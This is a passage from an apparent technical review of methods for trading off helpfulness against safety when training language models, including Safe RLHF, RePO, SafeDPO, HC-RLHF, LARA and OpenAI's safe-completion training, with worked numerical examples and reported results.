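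The reward can jump when the safety score crosses 0.15. An untagged answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Small errors in the safety model can therefore cause large changes in reward. Above 0.15, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't push answers well clear of the threshold. The rule can even give the less safe of two answers a higher reward. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while a perfectly safe but nearly useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

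The threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, though 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe. On untagged prompts, training scored the unsafe answers that it missed only on helpfulness. A higher threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have caused more harmless answers to be scored on safety alone.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a softer way to put one objective first. Their method, PAPO, adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When they conflict, it shrinks the primary one without letting it change sign:

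$$A = A_{\text{primary}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{secondary}}|}{|A_{\text{primary}}|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the secondary objective, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose safety is primary, $\alpha=1$, and an unsafe answer has advantages of −0.5 for safety and +1 for helpfulness. A plain sum gives +0.5, so training encourages the answer, while PAPO gives −0.02. PAPO then rescales the advantages within the group. This can change their signs, but it can't move this answer above one that is safer than average.

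This preserves the order of the answers better than the distances between them. A very helpful but unsafe answer ends up almost neutral, even though a developer might want training to discourage it strongly. Most of the tests covered mathematics and tool use, where correctness was the primary objective. In mathematics, average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 51.0% for GRPO with summed rewards. Yuan and colleagues also tried safety as the primary objective on two models that read images, and report that safety improved and helpfulness remained strong.

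### When the objectives pull in opposing directions

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step along either one then makes the other's objective worse.

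A toy model with two parameters might have a helpfulness gradient of (4, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 2). A small step in that direction changes safety in proportion to 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, so safety gets worse. The PCGrad method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds what is left. The result is about (2.2, 3.7), which improves both. A direction that improves both exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

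Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a related idea to preference data without training reward models. Their method, RACO, computes a separate DPO gradient for each objective. It adds these with the developer's weights to get $g_0$, then corrects the result:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}$$

The correction $\tilde G$ is another mixture of the gradients. An existing method called CAGrad chooses this mixture to help whichever objective is improving least. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.

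Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad could overcorrect towards the objective the developer cared about less. They therefore cap each objective's share of the mixture at the weight the developer gave it. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad proposes shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the cap reduces the second share to 0.2. In their tests on summaries, the cap helped most when the weights were very unequal.

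The safety tests used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and four models with about 4 billion parameters each. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of two weighted-loss methods. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates ranged from 53% to 77% across all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won more than half the time in five of the eight. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, some of its win rates were only 43% to 48%.

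Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge, since RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. The percentages are consistent with only 166 judgments per comparison, so a result within about 8 points of 50% could be chance. By that standard, RACO clearly won four of the eight comparisons at a weight of 0.8 and four at equal weights.

RACO comes with a proof that training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the weighted sum. Training on an ordinary weighted sum is meant to reach the same kind of point. RACO may find a better one, because neural networks have many such points, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

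Fang and colleagues raise a more direct doubt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own answers to general instructions and compared ways of combining the gradients. Reward and cost models provided the scores instead of people.

| How the gradients combine | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Removing conflicts (PCGrad) | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| CAGrad | 5.18 | 6.63 |
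| Balancing sizes | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Balancing sizes and removing conflicts (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

CAGrad, on which RACO builds, did no better than the plain sum, because the gradients agreed through most of training and there was little conflict to remove. The large gain came from balancing the gradients' lengths. ORPG does this by moving each length roughly towards its square root, so that a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes closer to 3 to 1. Much of what looks like conflict between helpfulness and safety may therefore be the scale problem again, in which one objective's gradient produces larger steps than the other's.

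The two studies don't contradict each other outright. Most general instructions are harmless, so a better answer can raise both scores. BeaverTails focuses on sensitive prompts, where a more helpful answer is often more harmful. Removing conflicts is more likely to help on that kind of data.

### Whether tuned weights do just as well

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one model for several jobs, have argued about gradient methods for years. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into two other languages and compared five specialised methods with fixed weights. Varying the fixed weights from 10% to 90% produced a trade-off curve between the two languages. For English into French and Chinese, every specialised method landed on that curve and none improved on it.

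They suspected that earlier studies had tuned the simple baseline too little. Changing which three learning rates they tried moved the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Using that time to train a model four times as deep improved results on both translation tasks.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that even equal weights could match or beat complex methods if the developer used standard techniques to prevent overfitting. Their tests included reinforcement learning, which makes the result more relevant to assistants, although none of these experiments measured helpfulness against safety.

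Equal weights work less well on harder problems. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) made a street-scene task progressively more demanding. Specialised methods gained an advantage once the model had three jobs, and a larger one when it had to recognise 19 kinds of object instead of 7. Gama and Grassi still found that well-chosen fixed weights could compete, but those weights are hard to find. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that the search takes more computation with every added task.

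*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed weights that perform well tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and it uses such measurements to choose weights without an exhaustive search. This fits the results from ORPG and suggests that a developer could get part of the benefit by measuring gradient sizes early in training and then fixing the weights.

With only two objectives, nine training runs would cover weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. That is practical for a small model, and a gradient method should have to produce better trade-offs than those runs before a developer adopts it. A method that adjusts itself during training is easier to justify for a very large model or a dozen rewards.

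Neither approach would recover the careful partial answer in the three-answer example. Both evaluate a policy by its average score on each objective, and a mixture of refusals and full answers has better averages than the partial answer. A developer who wants the partial answer has to change the scores or use a rule that evaluates each answer separately.

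## Treating safety as a limit rather than a score

Developers may be able to say how much harm is acceptable even if they can't say how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. They can then train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within that limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*, first released in 2023. Much of the later work on safety limits tries to fix that method's weaknesses.

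### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues had workers judge answers in two stages. The workers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

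Rankings alone can't define a safety limit, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. The team therefore trained its cost model on safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings. The labels push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A model trained only on rankings matched 55% of the safety labels, hardly better than guessing. With the labels, the cost model matched 96% in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

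The aim of training is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right]\le \tau$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward, $C$ is the cost and $\tau$ is the limit. Both averages run over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

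### How training adjusts the weight on safety

The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under a limit, turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; -\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-\tau\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of helpfulness points that one point of cost cancels out. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by the rule

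$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-\tau\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast it changes, and the logarithm keeps it above zero. The table uses the settings from the third round of Safe RLHF, where $\lambda$ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. The average costs in the table are invented.

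| Step | Average cost | Amount over the limit | New $\lambda$ | Safety's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 4 | −5 | −2 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 5 | −6 | −3 | 1.09 | 52% |

At each step, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, but the developer chooses only the limit, and the weight is adjusted during training to meet it.

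Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model with prompts and added the successful ones to the training set. On test prompts, the share of answers that workers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answer to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

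The team also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. A finer search might have closed some of the gap, since well-tuned fixed weights could match more complicated methods in the previous section's translation experiments. Safe RLHF is also expensive, with annotations costing about $70,000 and training equipment about $120,000. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also points to the memory needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy.

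### How very safe answers can offset harmful ones

A model can meet a limit on average safety and still give some unsafe answers. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the refusal scored 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, the full answer scored 1 and 0, and the careful partial answer scored 0.4 on both. Suppose average safety must be at least 0.4. A model that refuses 40% of the time and answers in full 60% of the time meets the limit exactly, and its average helpfulness is 0.6. Always giving the partial answer also meets the limit but scores only 0.4 for helpfulness, so training pushes the model toward the mixture. If every response had to score at least 0.4 for safety, the full answer would be ruled out and the partial answer would be the most helpful one left.

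Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

They also observed the problem in training, starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF made the model no safer because it already met the limit. At the end of their Safe RLHF runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

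As the previous section showed, a small change in the weight can switch the best policy in the three-answer example from always refusing to always answering in full. Because the weight changes during training, the policy could swing between these extremes and meet the limit only on average over time. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the theory guarantees safety for an average of the policies that training passes through, but a developer deploys only one of them. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces these swings, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update rule meant to make the final policy itself settle down.

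### Penalising each harmful answer

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which gives no credit for extra safety. It replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the model fails the test.

The same change rescues the careful partial answer. If the cost is 0.4 minus the safety score, the three answers get these totals:

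| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Ordinary penalty, $\lambda=1$ | Ordinary penalty, $\lambda=2$ | RePO's penalty, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full answer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the ordinary penalty, the partial answer loses at every value of $\lambda$. With RePO's penalty, it wins whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.5.

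RePO splits each batch of answers by cost. It trains on safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on unsafe ones for helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the remaining harm, up to a cap, and never falls. A high weight barely reduces helpfulness if the cost model is accurate, because safe answers carry no penalty.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on two models. The cost model that guided the training also graded the answers to one set of prompts, and GPT-4o graded answers to a mostly different set.

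| Model and training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | 44.0% | 23.7% | n/a |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, original | 41.6% | 22.0% | n/a |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

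RePO did better on every measure. The Alpaca comparison somewhat favors RePO, because it was compared with the model from the first of Safe RLHF's three rounds. The Llama comparison doesn't have this problem, since Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves. But GPT-4o still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, so penalizing each harmful answer does not guarantee that every answer is safe. Peng and colleagues also report no test of over-refusal.

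### Ruling out unsafe answers

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict limit that Dai and colleagues gave up. It treats unsafe answers as having a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never gives them and divides its probability among the safe answers according to their helpfulness. Suppose the starting model gives the partial answer 60% of the time and each extreme 20%, and the full answer counts as unsafe. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy gives the partial answer more than 99% of the time.

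SafeDPO needs no reward model or cost model. It takes pairs of answers in which people have marked the more helpful one and labelled each as safe or unsafe, and prepares them as follows:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the preference is reversed.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

It then runs ordinary DPO on the result, with an optional extra margin between safe and unsafe answers. BFPO, described earlier, orders answers in a similar way but also learns from pairs of unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues prove that, with ideal data and training, their method has the same solution as the strict limit. But a real model learns from a finite set of pairs and can still give unsafe answers.

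SafeDPO trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 27,000 preference pairs, and a cost model rated 95% to 98% of their answers harmless. Five human annotators compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF on 100 sensitive questions and found almost no difference. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, while Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The starting model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so both methods made the answers to these questions much safer but much less helpful.

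The two methods differed much more on XSTest, which includes 200 harmful prompts as well as its 250 harmless ones.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmful prompts with a harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Discarding the bad examples achieved little, which suggests that a model also has to learn from pairs in which the unsafe answer loses. Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO prevented 31 harmful replies and refused 23 more harmless prompts. But nearly half of the XSTest prompts were harmful, compared with 100 of the 10,000 requests in the earlier traffic. At the same rates, SafeDPO would prevent about 16 harmful replies in that traffic and refuse about 911 more harmless requests. It would be the better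 choice only if one harmful reply were at least as bad as 59 refusals. The true figure is probably lower, because XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately confusing, but a strict limit still suits some kinds of harm better than others.

### Testing the limit on fresh prompts

Even a limit on the average is hard to verify, because training measures the cost on a sample of prompts and may meet the limit there by luck. HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this in two steps. During training, it adds a safety margin to the average cost, and the margin is larger when costs vary more. It then tests the finished model on prompts that it kept out of training. The model passes only if

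$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le\tau$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost on the $m$ test prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average test cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 6 and the developer accepts a 10% chance of wrongly passing a model. With 100 test prompts, the upper confidence bound on the average cost is about 0.3, so the model fails. With 400 prompts, the bound is about −0.1, so the model passes. To be more certain, the developer needs more test prompts or a safer model.

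In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the safety limit. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would pass all 30 trials only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. In a separate test of five limits, with one run each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's more helpful on 30.

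HC-RLHF gives more confidence about the average cost, but it doesn't prevent safety compensation. A third method, RAD, compares the whole spread of costs (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*). It lines up the new model's costs with the starting model's, from lowest to highest, and requires the reductions to add up to a set amount. This measure ignores increases in cost. If the starting model's two answers have costs of 0 and 5 and the new model's have costs of −10 and 6, the measure records a large improvement even though the worst answer is now worse. The developer can avoid this by putting most of the weight on the most harmful answers.

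### Applying the limit while the model writes

Retraining a model whenever the limit changes is slow and expensive. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) applies the limit to the model's answers without retraining it. In the version that works best, the model writes several complete answers, and the system sends the one with the highest value of $R-\lambda C$.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that finding the best policy under an average limit only requires finding the right value of one number, $\lambda$. A weighted sum with the right weight can therefore produce any policy that an average limit can. The average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range, using a small set of calibration prompts.

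With the invented scores for the drug question, the choice of $\lambda$ has a large effect:

| Reply | Reward | Cost | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.6$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Warning without amounts | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Full answer with amounts | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |

The system sends the full answer at 0, the warning at 0.6 and the refusal at 2. The LARA experiments compared the same three values for Llama 3.2-3B, where calibration had chosen 0.6. Lower values violated the safety limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness for little extra safety.

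LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness, but Safe RLHF still had the best balance of the two. The system also has to generate several answers to each request, and it can send a good answer only if the model has written one. Some versions avoid writing several full answers by steering the model one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. However, the proof doesn't cover these versions, and all the ones tested were less helpful than the starting model.

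When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 when the reward and cost models were the graders. GPT-4o-mini was apparently rating general quality in both cases. Kim and colleagues noticed something similar. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, while people preferred the starting model. Ratings from a GPT judge are therefore weak evidence that a safety method does not reduce helpfulness.

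### Who sets the limit

Somebody has to choose a limit, just as somebody has to choose a weight, even though a limit looks more objective. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues lowered their limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, and the units have no meaning outside the cost model. Where zero falls depends on what annotators call unsafe. About 70 workers made those judgments using 14 categories, including controversial topics and politics. The research team rejected batches of labels that agreed with its own judgments less than 90% of the time.

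The mix of training prompts also changes what a limit on average cost permits. Suppose answers to harmless requests have an average cost of −6 and the limit is −3. If half the prompts are harmless, answers to the sensitive ones must average 0 or less. If 80% are harmless, answers to the sensitive ones can average as high as 9, which is far into the unsafe range. A team that adds cooking questions to the training set could loosen the safety limit without knowing it. Separate limits for each kind of harm would prevent this.

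The RAD paper suggests letting the company that deploys a model choose its tolerance, with almost none for medical use and more for a general assistant. But a medical assistant that refuses to discuss dangerous drug combinations may cause harm that its cost model doesn't count. A low tolerance makes sense for medical use only if the cost model also penalises harmful refusals.

Developers can use the multiplier to check their choice of limit. If calibration gives $\lambda=0.6$, tightening the limit by one point would lower helpfulness by about 0.6 points. A team can look at answers that differ by those amounts and decide whether the exchange is worthwhile, and if it isn't, the limit is wrong. A weighted sum requires the same judgment, but here the team makes it after seeing the consequences.

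### When the cost model is wrong

Every method here except SafeDPO relies on a cost model during training or when choosing answers. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the model gave an unsafe rating to a reply that described this as unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It gave the same rating to a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical".

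One study attributes some cost-model errors to the use of rankings in training. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer may then get a cost above zero, which marks it as harmful, only because the other answers were even safer. The study's cost model, trained only on labels, agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than when they used rankings and labels together. The two studies used different data and training methods, so they don't settle which design is better.

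The labels are another problem. Pandit and colleagues marked any content that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. By that rule, the full answer to the drug question counts as unsafe even when a nurse asks.

HC-RLHF and LARA trained their cost models on rankings alone. This weakens HC-RLHF's guarantee, because rankings don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. HC-RLHF can show statistically that the average score is below zero, but not that zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

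Strict limits are more sensitive to these errors. Suppose an answer's true cost is 0, and the cost model overestimates it by 2 half the time and underestimates it by 2 otherwise. Under an average limit, the errors cancel and give the correct value of 0. RePO's penalty counts the low scores as 0, so it averages 1 and training pushes the model away from an acceptable answer. Pandit and colleagues rejected limits on individual answers as brittle and kept an average limit with a fixed penalty for exceeding it. Safety compensation can therefore still occur in their method, although keeping costs between 0 and 1 restricts how much one very safe answer can offset.

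### Requests unlike the training data

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts that the test set contains. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. LARA has the same weakness, since its calibration prompts may differ from real traffic. Its developers suggest recalibrating on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of $\lambda$, but they haven't analysed how well this works.

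In the attacks on Safe RLHF, a small change in a request could produce a harmful answer. When researchers asked the model from the first round of training directly whether race made someone a good government official, it gave no harmful judgment. When they asked for a Python program to decide the same thing, it wrote one. After the team added successful attacks to the training data, the model from the third round refused. All of this work used single questions and answers, so it provides little evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation.

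The cost model may also be inaccurate on unfamiliar requests, in which case a low average cost doesn't show that the answers are safe. Peng and colleagues didn't use theirs to grade one group of test sets because they doubted its accuracy there. RAD improved harmlessness on HarmBench, whose prompts weren't part of its training. That is encouraging, but HarmBench is only one set of harmful requests. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proposes rewarding the model during training for trying prompts and answers that the preference data don't cover, so that people can label them. A developer can do something similar after release by regularly sampling new requests, having people label the answers and running the safety test again.

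## Training one model to give the most useful safe answer

Researchers have tried most of the methods so far on small open models. The best-documented unified design in a widely used product is safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It trains the assistant to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal.

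### Why refusal training depends on wording

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the request, answering in full if the user's purpose seemed acceptable and refusing outright if it didn't. This method, called refusal training, works well when somebody openly asks how to make a bomb, but badly when the purpose is unclear.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI use o3, a refusal-trained model from April 2025, to demonstrate the problem. They asked it in two ways for the same electrical details for setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 supplied the numbers when the request read like an engineering exercise, but when the request opened by asking how to light the material, o3 treated it as a weapons question and refused.

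Refusal training also leaves safety policy writers with two poor options in subjects such as virology. They can tell the model to refuse nearly every question, which turns away students and researchers, or let it answer and accept that some answers will contain dangerous detail.

OpenAI had already tried to make the training signal more precise with rule-based rewards, published in 2024. Yuan and colleagues describe them as the method OpenAI developed for GPT-4 to trade helpfulness against safety. The developer breaks a policy into short written rules, a language model scores each answer against them, and the developer adds this score to the helpfulness reward during training. This gives finer control than a single harm score, but because the rewards are added together, enough extra helpfulness can still make up for a broken rule.

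### Teaching three kinds of answer

Safe-completion training starts with a written policy for each category of harm, which states what an answer may contain. In the supervised stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a second model, also given the policy, removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from each request. The new model learns to apply the policy without being given it.

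This procedure comes from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3. Deliberative alignment told the model to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training gives it three options:

- It answers directly if the request is harmless.
- It gives general guidance without working instructions if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't ban it.
- It refuses, with a short reason and some alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

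OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which had been based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, for example by troubleshooting a plan or disclosing private data. The model can now describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms, but it can't write a guide. When a user's harmful intent is very clear, such as when they announce a plan to blow up a building, the model should still refuse even general information that it would give to somebody else.

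### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer to a safety-related request gets the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. The helpfulness score gives credit for doing what the user asked. It also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer way to reach the same goal. Both scores depend on the request and the final answer, not on the model's reasoning.

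In the earlier three-answer example, multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the careful partial answer and zero for both the refusal (0 × 1) and the full answer (1 × 0). The product therefore ranks the partial answer first, which no weighted sum of the two scores could do.

The same formula can select any of the three kinds of answer. The table lists invented scores for three requests, with helpfulness first and safety second.

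| Answer | Recipe for soup | Doses of an opioid and a sedative | Making a nerve agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| General answer without dangerous details | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Flat refusal | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

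The full answer scores highest for the soup, the general answer for the drugs, and the refusal with alternatives for the nerve agent. Unlike under Safe RLHF, a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one, because no safety score exceeds 1 and a harmful answer gets no credit for being helpful.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI say the aim is to maximise helpfulness while adhering strictly to the policy, but their formula can still reward a mild violation more than full compliance. If the full answer about the drugs had a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.7, higher than the general answer's. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 has to be twice as helpful as a fully safe one to earn the same reward.

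A flat refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent gets a reward of 0, the same as a complete recipe. If the model sampled only those two answers in training, the reward would not favour the refusal. The model's behaviour on the worst requests therefore depends on whether the helpfulness score rates a good refusal meaningfully above 0, and whether the supervised stage taught the model to write one.

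### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The versions differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. The team also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what users experienced, but it can't isolate the effect of the safety training because the two models also differed in design, data and general ability.

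The test used about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT conversations, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model marked the answers safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The table shows how the results changed with safe-completion training.

| Intent of request | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, helpfulness |
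|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | +9 percentage points | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | More than +1 | +10 percentage points | Gain |

One exception in the controlled pair was malicious requests about illegal activity, where the model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious.

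The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or more just by adding a paragraph to its refusals. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. The added paragraph will still have helped some people, because the grader that classified intent was cautious and labelled some dual-use requests as malicious.

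The helpfulness scores for dual-use requests have a different weakness because they leave out unsafe answers. Suppose full answers score 4 and refusals score 1. A refusal-trained model answers 80 of 100 dual-use requests in full and refuses 20, and the grader marks 40 of the full answers unsafe. The 60 safe responses, including the refusals, average 3.0. Now suppose a new model gives the same 40 safe full answers but responds to the other 60 requests with safe partial answers, which score 3. Its average is 3.4, an apparent gain of 0.4. But the first model would also have averaged 3.4 if its unsafe answers had counted as fully helpful. The new model gives more help on the 20 requests that were refused and less on the 40 that got unsafe answers.

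Human reviewers provided a better test because they compared all the answers, including the unsafe ones. OpenAI showed them 2,000 requests about illegal activity, each with answers from two unnamed models. Three to five people judged each set of comparisons, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgment | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
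| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the models with safe-completion training when asked which answer better balanced helping with avoiding harm. The share of answers they called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. These results are good evidence that people prefer the new behaviour overall, but weaker evidence about dual-use requests, because they combine all three kinds of intent and some of the lead must come from more considerate refusals. Reviewers still judged one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

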